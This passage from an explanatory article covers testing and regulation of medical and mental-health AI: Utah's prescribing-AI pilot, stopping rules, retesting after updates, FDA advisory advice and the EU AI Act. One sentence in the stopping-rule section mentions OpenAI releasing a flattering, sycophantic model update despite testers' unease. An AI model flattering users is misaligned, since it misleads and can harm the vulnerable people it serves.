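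Outside clinicians also reviewed the proposal. From now on, state-approved evaluators will also do a technical review of new proposals, which suggests that Nolla's did not get one. The policy office both negotiates the agreements and supervises the companies, so it has some interest in the pilots going well. It would help if the auditors published their findings themselves.

Outside review requires paying reviewers and adds some weeks of delay. For a product that can do only minor harm, occasional spot checks are enough. The contract also gives Nolla a reason to be careful without being told, because Nolla cannot disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs in its terms of service, and the state requires it to insure itself or buy malpractice cover.

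### When to stop

Utah's rules require severe adverse events, data breaches and critical system failures to be reported to regulators within 24 hours. The AI must then stop prescribing by itself, and doctors must resume checking every prescription. The state set this rule before launch, when nobody yet had sales to protect. OpenAI released its flattering update despite some testers' unease, which shows why it matters to set such rules before launch.

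Stopping after a single event suits a small pilot with mild drugs, but it wouldn't work for every product. Imagine a trial of a depression chatbot in which researchers expect five psychiatric emergencies even if the chatbot does no harm. Stopping at the first emergency would almost certainly end the trial of a harmless product. The researchers could instead choose a higher number:

| Stop when emergencies reach | Chance of stopping if the chatbot is harmless | Chance if it doubles the rate | Chance if it triples the rate |
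| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 8 | 13% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 | 3% | 54% | 93% |

No choice of number avoids both kinds of mistake. A larger trial would separate the harmless chatbot from the harmful one more clearly, but it would also expose more people before it stopped.

 A maker can skip staged release when the harm is trivial or when it can undo the harm completely.

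### After an update

Nolla's contract requires all parties to sign any change to the proposal, which includes the safety protocol. Whether a new version of the AI model counts as such a change depends on how closely the protocol describes the old one. Once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned about this kind of "scope creep" in the Doctronic pilot, TechTarget reports.

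Retesting a prescribing AI after an update can take little work. Nolla could run its 10,000 earlier cases through the old and new versions and ask doctors to review only those where the prescriptions differ. If 2% differ, that is 200 cases, or about 17 hours of work. If the differences are trivial, Nolla can reasonably keep its earlier evidence. If they are serious, or if Nolla adds a new drug or patient group, the AI should return to the first stage.

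This shortcut works less well for a therapy chatbot, which may word every reply differently even without an update. Unless an update is purely cosmetic, such as a new button colour, the developer could first give it to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compare how they and the other users feel some weeks later.

### What the FDA asks for

On 6 November 2025 a committee of outside experts advised the FDA on generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA asked them to imagine a chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults with major depression who have refused therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted trials whose participants resemble real patients, and statistics that account for adverse events and cases the device fails to detect. They doubted that patients on a waiting list were an ideal comparison group.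 If the chatbot operated without a clinician, they thought trials might need to show that it did as well as one with human involvement, and they wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials.

This advice covers much of the test file, but it is not binding. The committee also could not advise on everything. When the FDA asked about prescribing a chatbot to depressed children, the committee's chair replied, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," Law360 reported.

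The FDA has not yet turned the advice into specific requirements. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative AI devices in general. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the FDA proposes to judge a device by how serious its medical role is and how independently it acts. Before release, the device would undergo a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in a clinic. After release, its maker might have to monitor both the device and the foundation model underlying it.

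Passing a doctor's exam is not enough for an AI product with a million patients, although some critics of Utah's Doctronic pilot want AI to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. An AI with a blind spot can repeat the same mistake with every user, whereas a doctor with that blind spot harms only his or her own patients.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging devices on both scales, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. Requiring more evidence when the possible harm is greater would address part of this concern.

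*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by late September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental-health condition. People who talk to a chatbot about depression are therefore using products that the FDA has not authorised for that purpose. Most distressed users already have widely available generative AI tools. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the committee's November meeting concerned products intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition, and that its chair said it would not focus on these widely available tools.

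### Europe's rules and developers' own policies

The EU AI Act is more specific about testing. Makers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse and effects on children and other vulnerable groups. They must test a system before release against measures and thresholds they set in advance, monitor it afterwards, and have it assessed again after a substantial change. The Act doesn't prescribe a comparator or a number of test subjects, and it lets many makers assess their own systems.

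The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

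Developers' policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, focus on catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons. They are strongest on deliberate misuse, and they can lead a company to add safeguards or delay a release. They are much less useful for finding out whether a depressed user gets better or worse. The companies also write these policies themselves and can change them.

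None of these arrangements ties the number of people in a trial to the rate of harm that a maker claims:

| Part of the test file | Utah's pilot | FDA committee's advice | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers' policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise claim | Targets for agreement and adverse events | Outcomes suited to the intended use | Thresholds set in advance | Mainly thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
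| Comparator | Doctors judging the same cases | Preferably not a waiting list | None prescribed | Varies |
| Susceptible people | Mostly kept out | Participants like real patients | Makers must consider them | Some tests, such as OpenAI's on distressed users |
| Foreseeable misuse | Auditors stress-test the guardrails | Warnings about overuse | Makers must consider it | Strong on deliberate misuse |
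| Sample size | 100 patients, then up to 500 | No number | No number | No common standard |
| Outside review | Clinicians, the state and auditors | Independent investigators | Required for some systems | Mostly voluntary |
| Stopping rule | Pause after any severe adverse event | Monitoring, but no fixed rule | Makers must correct or withdraw faulty systems | The company decides |
| Retesting | All parties must sign changes to the protocol | Monitoring over time | New assessment after a substantial change | Usually for major new models |
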